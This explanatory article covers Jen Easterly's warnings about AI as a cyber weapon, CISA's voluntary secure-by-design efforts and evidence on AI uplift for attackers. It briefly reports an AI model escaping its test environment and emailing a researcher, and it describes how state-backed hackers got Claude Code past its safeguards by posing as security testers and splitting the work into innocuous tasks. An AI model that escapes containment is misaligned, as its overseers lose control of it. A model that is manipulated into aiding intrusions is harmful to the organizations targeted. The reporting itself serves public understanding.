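# Jen Easterly's warnings about AI-enabled cyber threats

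## Easterly's office and her case against insecure software

Jen Easterly is an American cybersecurity specialist who directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, from July 2021 to January 2025. In 2023 and 2024 she warned that artificial intelligence could become the most powerful weapon of the century. She worried most about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. She argued that it would make unskilled attackers more capable and that states such as China would use it without restraint. She also thought AI could help defenders, and that became her main theme after she left office. Her warnings built on an older complaint, which at first had little to do with AI, that companies sell software full of flaws and leave their customers to deal with the consequences.

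Easterly spent more than twenty years in Army intelligence and cyber operations, with tours in Haiti, the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan. Her official biography, CISA's *Jen Easterly* (2023), credits her with setting up the Army's first cyber battalion and playing an instrumental part in creating US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. She then worked on counterterrorism, first as a deputy at the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, and then at the White House, where she was senior director from 2013 to 2016, according to Just Security's *Jen Easterly*. She joined the bank Morgan Stanley in 2017 to build its cybersecurity center, as Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *Jen Easterly* notes, and stayed until President Biden picked her for CISA in 2021. At an April 2023 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA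 2025* (2023), she answered a question about AI by recalling the "dark side" she had seen in the Army and at the White House.

### A voluntary agency

Congress created CISA within the Department of Homeland Security in November 2018 and gave it two jobs. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies, where it can install monitoring tools and hunt for intruders itself. It also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, pipelines, transport, hospitals and communications. Private firms own much of that infrastructure, and CISA has far less authority over them than over federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the arrangement as a set of voluntary partnerships across 16 sectors.

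CISA's founding act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new regulatory or enforcement powers, according to its section 5, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Subchapter XVIII—Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber chief Krebs says success of CISA depends on voluntary collaboration* quotes Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, telling an audience of lawyers and industry officials that its work was "exclusively voluntary". Easterly described it to the House in much the same words, and she thought the arrangement had advantages because companies would talk more freely to a partner than to a regulator. But Rep. Yvette Clarke, who had chaired the subcommittee, told her that CISA's mission had outgrown its authorities.

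CISA could, however, scan the internet for vulnerable systems and use a subpoena to identify their owners so that it could warn them. Clark Hill's *CISA Regulations Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents and Critical Infrastructure Proceeding* (2026) describes a further measure, a 2022 law that will require infrastructure firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* explains that the requirement takes effect only once the agency completes a final rule, and it did not publish a proposed rule until 2024. So in the spring of 2023 Easterly did not know how many attacks were taking place. She acknowledged this to the House subcommittee, saying that anyone who claimed the number was going up or down was relying on anecdote. The same caution applies to any trend that she or others described in that period.

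An official in this position has little power to give software companies orders. She can shame or praise a company, or frighten its customers, so Easterly did much of her job through speeches and articles.

### How an ordinary attack works

Most attacks follow a fairly simple sequence. Two of the most common ways in are phishing and an unrepaired vulnerability. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware, which is software written to do harm. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to get in or cause damage. The software's maker usually issues a repair, called a patch, but many customers install it late or never. Either route gives the attacker access to perhaps one account or machine. From there, the attacker looks around, collects more passwords and moves to more valuable systems, then steals data or disrupts operations,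 and often does both. Ransomware, for instance, is malware that locks data until the victim pays a ransom. Many gangs copy the data first so they can threaten to publish it if the victim has good backups and refuses to pay.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows how little skill this can take. Colonial carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast consumes. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified that the attackers got in with a single stolen password (Reuters, *One password allowed hackers to disrupt Colonial Pipeline, CEO tells senators*, 2021). It opened an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using and that lacked multifactor authentication, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone.

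The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of the hearing where Blount spoke, describes the rest of what happened. The attackers, a Russia-based criminal group called DarkSide, copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the company's business computers. Colonial disconnected the systems that run the pipeline to keep the intruders from reaching them, so the company itself cut off the fuel. The shutdown lasted six days and led to gas shortages and an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington, D.C., according to Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023). Blount paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, about $4.4 million at the time, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

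CISA's part in this was small. It could help only if the victim asked, and its acting director had told senators that he doubted Colonial would have called if the FBI had not brought the agency in. Blount disputed this. When the government later issued binding directives to pipeline owners, it had to go through the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security. A specialist at GAO, the audit office of Congress, has explained that CISA worked with that agency on the directives.

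Easterly, who took over CISA two months after the attack, returned to the subject often. Two years after the attack, in *The Attack on Colonial Pipeline*, Easterly and Fanning (2023) called it the moment when the weakness of a connected society became a "kitchen table issue". Tom Fanning ran the electric utility Southern Company and chaired CISA's advisory committee. They blamed an industry that had sacrificed security for features and speed to market. That is only partly fair as a description of Colonial. A product that required more than a password would have stopped DarkSide, but Colonial could also have stopped it by closing its unused accounts.

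### The case against the vendors

Easterly made the general argument twice in February 2023. On February 1, she and Eric Goldstein, who headed CISA's cybersecurity work, published "Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity" in *Foreign Affairs*. On February 27, she gave a longer version in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University titled "Unsafe at Any CPU Speed." The title echoed that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous American cars.

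Easterly's case starts with economics. "The incentives for developing and selling technology have eclipsed customer safety in importance," she and Goldstein wrote, in a line quoted by Nextgov's *CISA Director Calls Out Industry Using Consumers as Cyber 'Crash Test Dummies'* (2023). A vendor that ships early wins customers, who cannot see the software's flaws when they buy it. If an attacker later finds one, the school or hospital that bought the software takes the loss, because the vendor has usually disclaimed liability in the contract. A firm that delays a product by six months to make it safer therefore bears the whole cost and collects only a small part of the benefit. Some firms even profit from weak security. Easterly complained to the House subcommittee about cloud providers that charge extra for security logs, the records a customer needs to notice an intrusion.

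At Carnegie Mellon she called intrusions a symptom of unsafe products. She drew on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that people can grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. Easterly thought the software industry had done the same with its monthly "Patch Tuesday", a regular date for repairing products already on sale. She mainly compared software to cars. For the first half of the twentieth century people blamed accidents on bad drivers. Attention then moved to the manufacturers, and seat belts and airbags became standard equipment at no extra charge. Security Boulevard's *Innovation at the Expense of Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a passage from Foreign Affairs that makes the same argument, calling for a "fundamental shift of responsibility" to technology providers.

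Easterly wanted software to be secure by design, meaning that makers should build security into a product before selling it and not leave it to customers. She asked them to turn on protective features by default at no extra charge, be open about flaws, and hold executives accountable for the results. She did not think regulation would solve everything. She suggested that the government could use its purchasing power, and that Congress could stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract while shielding those that develop their software carefully.

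The main evidence in the speech is a pair of figures on multifactor authentication. Apple, which turns it on by default, said that 95 percent of iCloud users had it, while fewer than 3 percent of Twitter users did. The two services differ in other ways, but the default probably explains most of the gap, which is hard to attribute to Apple having more careful customers.

The other piece concerns memory-safe languages, which prevent a large class of common vulnerabilities. Older languages such as C and C++ let a programmer write code that reads or overwrites memory it should never touch, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take control of a machine. Rust, Go, Python and Java prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Easterly attributed about two-thirds of known vulnerabilities to them, and reported that Google had found no such vulnerabilities in the Rust code of its Android phone software.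 The two-thirds figure looks too broad. It is close to what Microsoft and Google's Chrome team had published about their own products, which rely heavily on C and C++, and much other software fails in other ways. The Android result is more convincing, but it concerns new code. It offers little help with old software that is still in use and costly to repair or replace, a problem for which Easterly would later turn to AI.

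Industry offered little public opposition. In a blog post responding to the Foreign Affairs article, Google (2023) agreed with nearly all of it and added that countries should coordinate their rules. But Google did not mention legal liability, and it recommended modern cloud systems, which it sells.

Rep. Troy Carter of Louisiana raised a better objection at the April 2023 hearing. He asked how the shift of responsibility would affect the price of software, and what economic model the department had for it. Easterly could not say. She told him she would "much rather pay it at the front end" than buy an unsafe product and suffer a ransomware attack later. Carter agreed, but pointed out that many people are poor, and that a small extra fee can decide whether someone on a fixed income buys at all. Easterly replied, "Hundred percent," and the exchange ended.

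Easterly could have given a fuller answer. Fixing a flaw once, before the software ships, ought to cost less than having a million customers patch it or suffer from it, and the small organizations that can least afford a breach already pay for bad software in these ways. But a lower total cost does not settle how that cost is divided. If vendors add the same amount to every price, a family on a fixed income pays as much as a bank. Easterly brought no figures to the hearing, so Carter's question remained open.

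### The 2024 pledge

Changing liability law was up to Congress, but CISA could ask companies to act voluntarily. In May 2024 it asked software makers to sign its public *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals. Signers commit to increase the use of multifactor authentication, cut back on default passwords, reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability, get more customers to install patches, publish a policy that protects outside researchers who report flaws, describe known flaws accurately in public records, and give customers a way to detect intrusions.

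These goals are sensible, but the commitment to them is weak. A signer promises a good-faith effort over one year and may choose which products to start with. CISA encourages signers that make no measurable progress to explain why. The pledge covers business software but not consumer products, although Easterly had told Carter that she wanted a world where she did not have to teach her 90-year-old mother to set up multifactor authentication on a phone. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

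CISA announced 68 signers when it launched the pledge and later counted more than 250. Its page for collecting their results, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, lists ten companies, but that is not a count of those that kept the pledge, because a company could make progress without sending CISA a link. Some of the listed changes are substantial. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that by November 2025 it would block logins that rely on a password alone. But companies choose what to publish, and public reports cannot show whether Snowflake would have done the same without the pledge.

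ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* contrasts the pledge with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is legally binding and exposes firms that break it to prosecution. The United States has no equivalent, and in October 2025 Easterly was still complaining in *Foreign Affairs* that the country had no enforceable baseline for software security.

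### The arrival of ChatGPT

Easterly spoke at Carnegie Mellon three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By then, millions of people who had never used generative AI before were asking the chatbot for essays, letters and working computer code. On March 27, 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that it expected criminals to use such systems to write convincing phishing messages in large numbers. It added that people with little technical knowledge could now get help with malicious code.

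A few days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had released an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The laboratories did not pause. At the April hearing, Rep. Carlos Gimenez of Florida made the usual argument against a pause, that America's adversaries would not slow down.

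Easterly extended her history of insecure software to AI. She told Carter that nobody had thought about security when building the internet forty years earlier, when writing the software that ran on it, or when social media companies were moving fast and breaking things. She said the same thing was now happening with AI, and nobody knew what the outcome would be. Later in the session, she compared AI with nuclear weapons.

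## 2023: AI compared with nuclear weapons

Easterly had already made the nuclear comparison twice that month. On April 3, 2023, she told journalists that nuclear weapons were arguably the most powerful technology of the last century, and that AI was the most powerful technology of this one. According to the National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), she added that governments had built nuclear weapons and had reason to keep them safe, while the companies building AI were trying to maximize profit and beat their competitors. She thought the open letter asking for a pause had raised an important subject but had not been well received.

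Three days later, she joined a panel on the government's new cybersecurity strategy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Someone asked whether existing law was enough to deal with AI. Easterly thought it was not and called AI "the most powerful technology capability and maybe weapon of this century", as quoted in The Record's *CISA director*. MeriTalk reported that she also worried that terrorists, criminals and hostile states would use AI to turn genetic engineering and biotechnology into weapons.

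Easterly dropped the "maybe" at the House hearing on April 27. When Rep. Mike Ezell of Mississippi asked her to name the greatest cybersecurity threat, she gave two "epoch-defining" ones, China and AI. A few minutes later, she began an answer to Gimenez with "I am not an AI technical expert" and went on to say that AI "will also be the most powerful weapons of this century", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript. She did not cite any study or incident that had made her more certain since the Atlantic Council panel. When Rep. Eric Swalwell asked whether AI would make it cheaper to break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything, she said that she had no technical study but "would assume so".

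On May 5, Easterly opened the second day of a security summit at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. Voice of America's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* quotes her as saying that AI "will also be the most powerful weapon of our time". CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the 'most powerful weapon'* softened "will" to "may" in its headline. Easterly also said that the consequences of putting speed before security had so far been "pretty steep but not existential", but that "AI is different."

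In an interview at the summit, printed in The Vanderbilt Hustler's *General Paul Nakasone and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Director Jen Easterly* (2023), Easterly described the threat at the time as "a lot of ransomware", much of it against schools and universities. Her larger fears were about the next couple of years. She expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 shortly before the November 2024 election, but it came out in August 2025.

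Easterly used her strongest language on May 31, at an event hosted by Axios. The day before, more than 350 researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Easterly said that if the signers believed this, they should act on it, and she asked them to think about how to slow down "so we don't cause an extinction event for humanity", according to Nextgov's *AI and China are 'defining challenges of our time,' CISA director says*. Her request was reasonable, since the signers included Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI. But she relied on the signers' judgment about extinction and offered no argument of her own.

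### The argument and its weak points

Easterly's argument across the five appearances is fairly clear. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, the most dangerous weapons of the last century, and had strong reasons not to use them. Private companies are building AI, and each has a reason to release its product before a rival does. The technology then spreads quickly to everyone, including people who want to do harm. Easterly saw no legal regime ready to deal with this. She had already seen safety added late to the internet, software and social media, which led to a multibillion-dollar security industry and harm to children's mental health.

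Easterly was too generous to governments. At the Atlantic Council she said there had been "no incentive" to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. Much of the later restraint came from fear of retaliation, which began only once a rival also had bombs. Public ownership did not prevent an arms race either, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. This history does little to excuse the AI companies, though. If fear of retaliation was a major reason for restraint, AI is in a worse position, because it is hard to threaten an anonymous criminal using a chatbot.

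The two technologies also differ physically. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can count. Anyone who has a piece of software can copy it at almost no cost. Training a leading AI model requires many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can monitor, but they lose control of the model once a company publishes it or a thief copies it. However, a warhead can destroy a city on its own, while a stolen model is dangerous only if it can act through people or machines.

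Easterly told the Vanderbilt audience that one person would use AI to plan a dinner party and another to plan a cyberattack. Governments can keep nuclear weapons from nearly everyone without depriving them of anything useful, but they could not do the same with AI. Chemistry is probably a closer comparison, because people use the same knowledge to make fertilizer and explosives. Governments restrict certain substances and uses and leave the rest of the field alone.

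She also exaggerated the lack of law. She told the Atlantic Council that companies were deploying AI "without any legal barriers, without any regulation", but days earlier Italy's data protection agency had temporarily banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds. It would have been fairer to say that few laws covered dangerous capabilities.

Her point about incentives still holds, because it does not depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons. She had already argued in February, about ordinary software, that a firm loses by delaying a product to make it safer. Companies have some reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and their reputations. Anthropic, a leading AI company, once withheld a model that had escaped its closed test environment and emailed a researcher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic did so voluntarily,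 and its competitors were free to choose differently.

### The race with China

At the hearing, Gimenez opposed a pause. He told Easterly that an adversary ahead in military AI would have a "huge" advantage, so the United States had to keep going. He also thought that only AI could defend against AI, and asked whether the government was working on it. Easterly did not say whether the country should slow down. She replied that a lot of work was under way on both defense and offense, then described her fears about China, terrorists and criminals before turning to nuclear weapons.

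She came closer to an answer later in the session, when she told Swalwell that China was introducing AI with "a huge amount of regulation" and the United States was not. If Chinese companies also face rules, an American law need not give China the lead. At Vanderbilt, however, she said the Chinese rules were meant to ensure that AI "represents Chinese values", as quoted in The National Law Review's *CISA Director Urges Regulation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She wanted American rules to do the same for democratic values. Rules about what a chatbot may tell the public probably do little to slow the military research that worried Gimenez. Easterly had also told the subcommittee that America's adversaries act "with impunity" where a democracy would hold back, which is a reason to worry about falling behind them.

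Easterly could have drawn a better reply from the history of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter adversaries but still signed treaties limiting their missiles, partly because each side could count the other's missiles by satellite. Nobody can count copies of an AI model that way, so a similar treaty on AI would be harder to verify. Gimenez therefore had a strong case against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to test their models before release. Such testing would delay products but need not stop research.

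### From self-regulation to "Self-policing isn't enough"

Easterly supported regulation and meant self-regulation as a stopgap. At Vanderbilt she favored "smart use of regulation" and said innovation did not have to come at the expense of safety or security. Less than four weeks later, at the Axios event, she asked AI companies to "think about self-regulation" while the government was "trying to put a regulatory framework in place". She could ask for little more, because her agency relied on voluntary cooperation.

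By November 2025, Easterly had been out of office for ten months and was blunter. "Self-policing isn't enough," she said in an interview at FIA Expo, a futures industry conference. She repeated the nuclear comparison almost unchanged, calling AI systems "the most powerful weapons of our lifetime" and pointing out that the companies building them answer to investors. FIA's *Easterly* (2025), published on November 24, dates the interview to November 17.

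"The problem isn't regulation; the problem is dumb, sloppy regulation," Easterly said, citing an example from her time at CISA. In 2022, the agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had pursued competing rules on reporting cyber incidents, with different requirements and deadlines. Rep. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the April 2023 hearing, had raised the same problem with her. He cited a banking industry witness who estimated that security staff in finance spend 30 to 40 percent of their time on compliance.

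Easterly wanted a single federal framework for AI that sets oversight by level of risk, and she named the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 as models. The European law fits that description fairly well, since it bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others. The California law instead mainly requires the developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That approach arguably fits her fears better, because a general-purpose chatbot has no single use that a regulator could assign to a risk level.

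### Would AI help people make biological weapons?

Easterly's most serious specific claim was that AI would help people make biological weapons. At Vanderbilt she asked her audience to imagine a "not to distant future" in which terrorists and criminals had how-to guides and "auto-generated shopping lists" for cyber, chemical and biological weapons. She cited no evidence for this, and little existed in May 2023.

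*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Their tasks modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in laboratories. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

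Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished all three. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (about 69 percent, against 55 percent of the others), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

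The trial tested something like Easterly's shopping lists. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups were about as likely to request the right materials, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It may also have made the work look easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would first have to find a laboratory and materials. The models are now well over a year old.

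Anthropic has published more worrying judgments about its newer models. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new kinds. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1, which it said could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" produce a known weapon. That is close to what Easterly predicted, but it is a company's assessment of its own product, and nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with these models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the verdict on new kinds of weapons depends heavily on labor-intensive tests.

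Anthropic also changed the definition behind that verdict in 2026. The Next Web reported that the company's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new wording leaves out other ways AI could help (Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help the relevant groups, so the models might well have crossed the old threshold.

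Safeguards are also under commercial pressure. Anthropic's Fable 5, a public model, switched to a less capable model when it detected a risky question about biology, and it often did so for harmless questions about health or schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut these switches by about 85 percent in August. Both changes may be sensible, but a company that sets its own limits can also move them, which is the practical case for Easterly's view that self-policing is not enough.

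### What CISA did in November 2023

CISA could not impose limits on AI companies, and its output in 2023 was more modest than its director's speeches. In November it published a roadmap for its own work on AI, covering the agency's use of AI, the security of AI systems, the protection of critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperation with other agencies and countries, and staff training. Easterly later said the roadmap's purpose was to help CISA "better defend the networks and systems and data that Americans rely on every day" (Friedman, 2025, *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*).

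Later that month, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released joint guidelines for secure AI development. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and 20 other international partners joined them, according to northeastNOW's *AI systems 'can be weaponized,' warns top U.S. cyber official*. The voluntary guidelines applied secure-by-design principles to AI systems, from planning to daily operation. In an interview promoting them, Easterly again mentioned biological and chemical weapons, and said that AI systems "can be weaponized if they are not created securely".

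Good security makes it harder to steal a model or tamper with it, but a chatbot with no software flaws can still give a dangerous answer to a paying customer. To prevent that, a company has to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter its inputs and outputs, and CISA had no power to require either.

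## 2024: AI in the hands of criminals and hostile states

In May 2024, Easterly predicted to a reporter at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering, that generative AI would make "people who are less sophisticated actually better" at doing harm, as quoted in Axios' *AI makes it easier for anyone to become a cybercriminal*. She also expected AI to worsen existing threats, including spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person), voice cloning, foreign influence campaigns, and deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people). She gave little evidence for these predictions, saying people could assume that "a powerful tool will create a powerful weapon."

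The assumption was reasonable. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

### How AI lowers the barrier to entry

An attacker needs different skills at different stages, and a beginner usually lacks most of them. Phishing requires a believable message in the victim's own language, and clumsy grammar used to give many of these messages away. A chatbot writes fluently in dozens of languages. It can also tailor each message to what the target has published about their job and colleagues, so attackers can now do spear phishing in bulk instead of spending time on each victim. Voice cloning similarly helps them make believable phone calls. To exploit an unpatched vulnerability, an attacker has to understand a technical notice and work out which systems have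 the flaw, and AI can help with both.

Beginners probably get stuck most often after breaking into a network. Every network is different, and an intruder who doesn't recognize what is on the screen may give up or set off an alarm. A chatbot can explain what is on the screen, and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps and little human direction, can try the next step itself. Later, AI can pick out the valuable stolen files and draft the ransom demand.

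The barrier to cybercrime was already fairly low, however. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, rented its ransomware to other criminals, so they did not need to write their own. AI also does not remove some of the hard parts of crime, such as laundering the ransom and staying out of prison. Sabotaging a power plant requires knowledge of its particular equipment.

Easterly often paired the claim that AI lets more people launch cyberattacks with the claim that it makes skilled attackers faster. These claims need different evidence, because a tenfold rise in attacks could come from ten times as many criminals or from the same gangs working ten times as fast. They also call for different defenses. A beginner will often move on from an account protected by multifactor authentication, while a faster expert leaves even a careful organization less time to install a patch.

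In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has worried more about "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, The Record reported.

### China and Volt Typhoon

Easterly's gravest warnings in 2024 were about Chinese hackers and had little to do with AI. On January 31, she told the House Select Committee on China that a crisis on the other side of the world, by which she meant a war over Taiwan, could endanger Americans at home through "the disruption of our pipelines" and the pollution of their water (The Wire China, 2024). She believed Chinese state actors were preparing to cause panic in the United States and slow its military response.

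Her main evidence was a group called Volt Typhoon. Microsoft announced in May 2023 that it had found the group inside American infrastructure, including water treatment plants on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with large military bases. Investigators then found it on the mainland. Most state hackers steal information, but Timothy Haugh, who directed the National Security Agency, said there was no "valid intelligence reason" to be looking at a water plant. CISA's teams found Chinese hackers in critical infrastructure 97 times in fiscal year 2023, according to The Wire China.

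Easterly called these discoveries the "tip of the iceberg", and she was still using the phrase when she left office. In January 2025 she admitted that nobody knew the full extent of the intrusions, partly because some of the hackers had gone quiet after the publicity (FDD's *Infrastructure Security in the Cyber Age* (2025)). The intrusions that CISA found are solid evidence, but her estimate of how many remained undiscovered was an informed guess.

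Nothing in Easterly's accounts of Volt Typhoon suggests that the hackers needed AI. They got in through routers, firewalls and similar devices, largely by exploiting known defects. Once inside, they used programs that came with the operating system, which left defenders little malware to detect. "In many cases, we've made it easy for them," Easterly wrote in CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, published the same day as the FDD event. She did not mention AI in that article, and it did not come up in her December 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief about China. Volt Typhoon is much better evidence for her older complaint about insecure products than for her warnings about AI.

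Easterly predicted that China would use AI without the restraint of a democracy, because of what she called an "asymmetry of values". "Norms are for good guys," she told Axios. Volt Typhoon gave her some basis for this prediction, since it suggested that Beijing was prepared to put civilians at risk.

Easterly told the FDD audience that she felt "very, very strongly" that the United States should also be able to threaten its adversaries' critical infrastructure, including China's, as a deterrent. Several experts told The Wire China that the United States was probably doing this already. Its forces may well follow stricter rules than China's about when to use such access. Still, the forecast doesn't depend on the two countries having different values, because China would have a reason to use AI for hacking as soon as the tools worked.

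### The 2024 election

Easterly made a more precise forecast about the November 2024 election, telling Axios that AI "won't fundamentally introduce new threats into this election." She thought the voting systems were more secure than ever, but worried that Russia, China and Iran, which were already trying to undermine Americans' trust in the result, would use generative AI to do more of it.

She had good reason to be calm about the voting systems, because better chatbots do not change how decentralized they are. Americans vote in thousands of separately run counties, and James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that there is "no single point of control" to hack.

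Two months after the vote, she told the FDD audience that AI had "inflamed" some of the foreign influence activity, but that most of it came from the existing capabilities of America's adversaries, particularly Russia. She said intelligence analysts had worked overnight on one of the fake videos, and by the next morning the government could say publicly what it knew. Mark Montgomery, who interviewed her, said his think tank had studied the Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts and concluded that they had failed.

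This fits her forecast, though she was partly assessing her own agency's work and didn't say how many of the videos used AI. Her prediction that AI would make foreign influence worse was so loose that a handful of videos would confirm it. Her prediction that AI would bring no fundamentally new threat also held up, and it would have been easier to disprove.

### A Chinese group using an American model

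The best support for her forecast about China came in November 2025, ten months after she left office, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the campaign. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. To get past the model's safeguards, they pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defenses, and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless.

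Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Outside researchers doubted that figure, Ars Technica reported that month. Critics complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces other defenders would need to check its account. The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, so counting actions understates how much of the judgment was theirs. Anthropic also said the model made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

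An AI company has mixed motives for publishing such a report, because it advertises the company's vigilance and the power of its product. But Anthropic could see the hackers' requests directly, and few outsiders could. Its general claim that a Chinese group tried this and sometimes succeeded is more trustworthy than the percentage.

The case mainly supports the claim about skilled attackers. A state-backed group could have spied on these targets without AI, though probably more slowly and with more staff. The operation was espionage, so it does not show China using AI for the sabotage that Easterly feared most.

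Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated the dangerous users from the rest, but "orchestration", roughly the ability to direct AI through a whole operation, did. If that is right, the distinction between beginners and experts is becoming less useful. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and a ban does not show that an attack succeeded.

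### The unskilled attacker of February 2026

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes a case closer to what Easterly predicted in her Axios interview. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into several devices, which had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication.

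AI helped an unskilled person attack on a large scale, but the attack would have failed if the victims had followed the advice CISA had been giving for years. GAO took the case from industry reporting without investigating it independently, and one case cannot show how many unskilled people use AI this way.

GAO describes a more sophisticated operation from June 2026, in which an attacker used several AI agents to learn how to avoid detection. The agents read security research, looked for new techniques and tested malicious code against different security products. A well-run criminal group could do this without AI, but it would need skilled people for each job.

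State actors have also used deepfakes, one of the threats on Easterly's 2024 list. David Liebenberg, who leads the tracking of state-backed groups at Cisco's security research arm, told a conference in September 2026 that such groups were using AI-generated video to pass job interviews at large companies. Some of these applicants had been hired, according to CIO Dive, which could give them company logins and remove the need to break in.

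On June 22, 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They expected new models to transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was among the signers. By then Easterly's view had become the official position of five governments. The statement matters politically, but it contains no cases or figures, so it adds more authority than evidence to her argument. The agencies may know things they cannot publish, which outsiders cannot assess.

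### The rise in the fall of 2026

On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping software makers find huge numbers of vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

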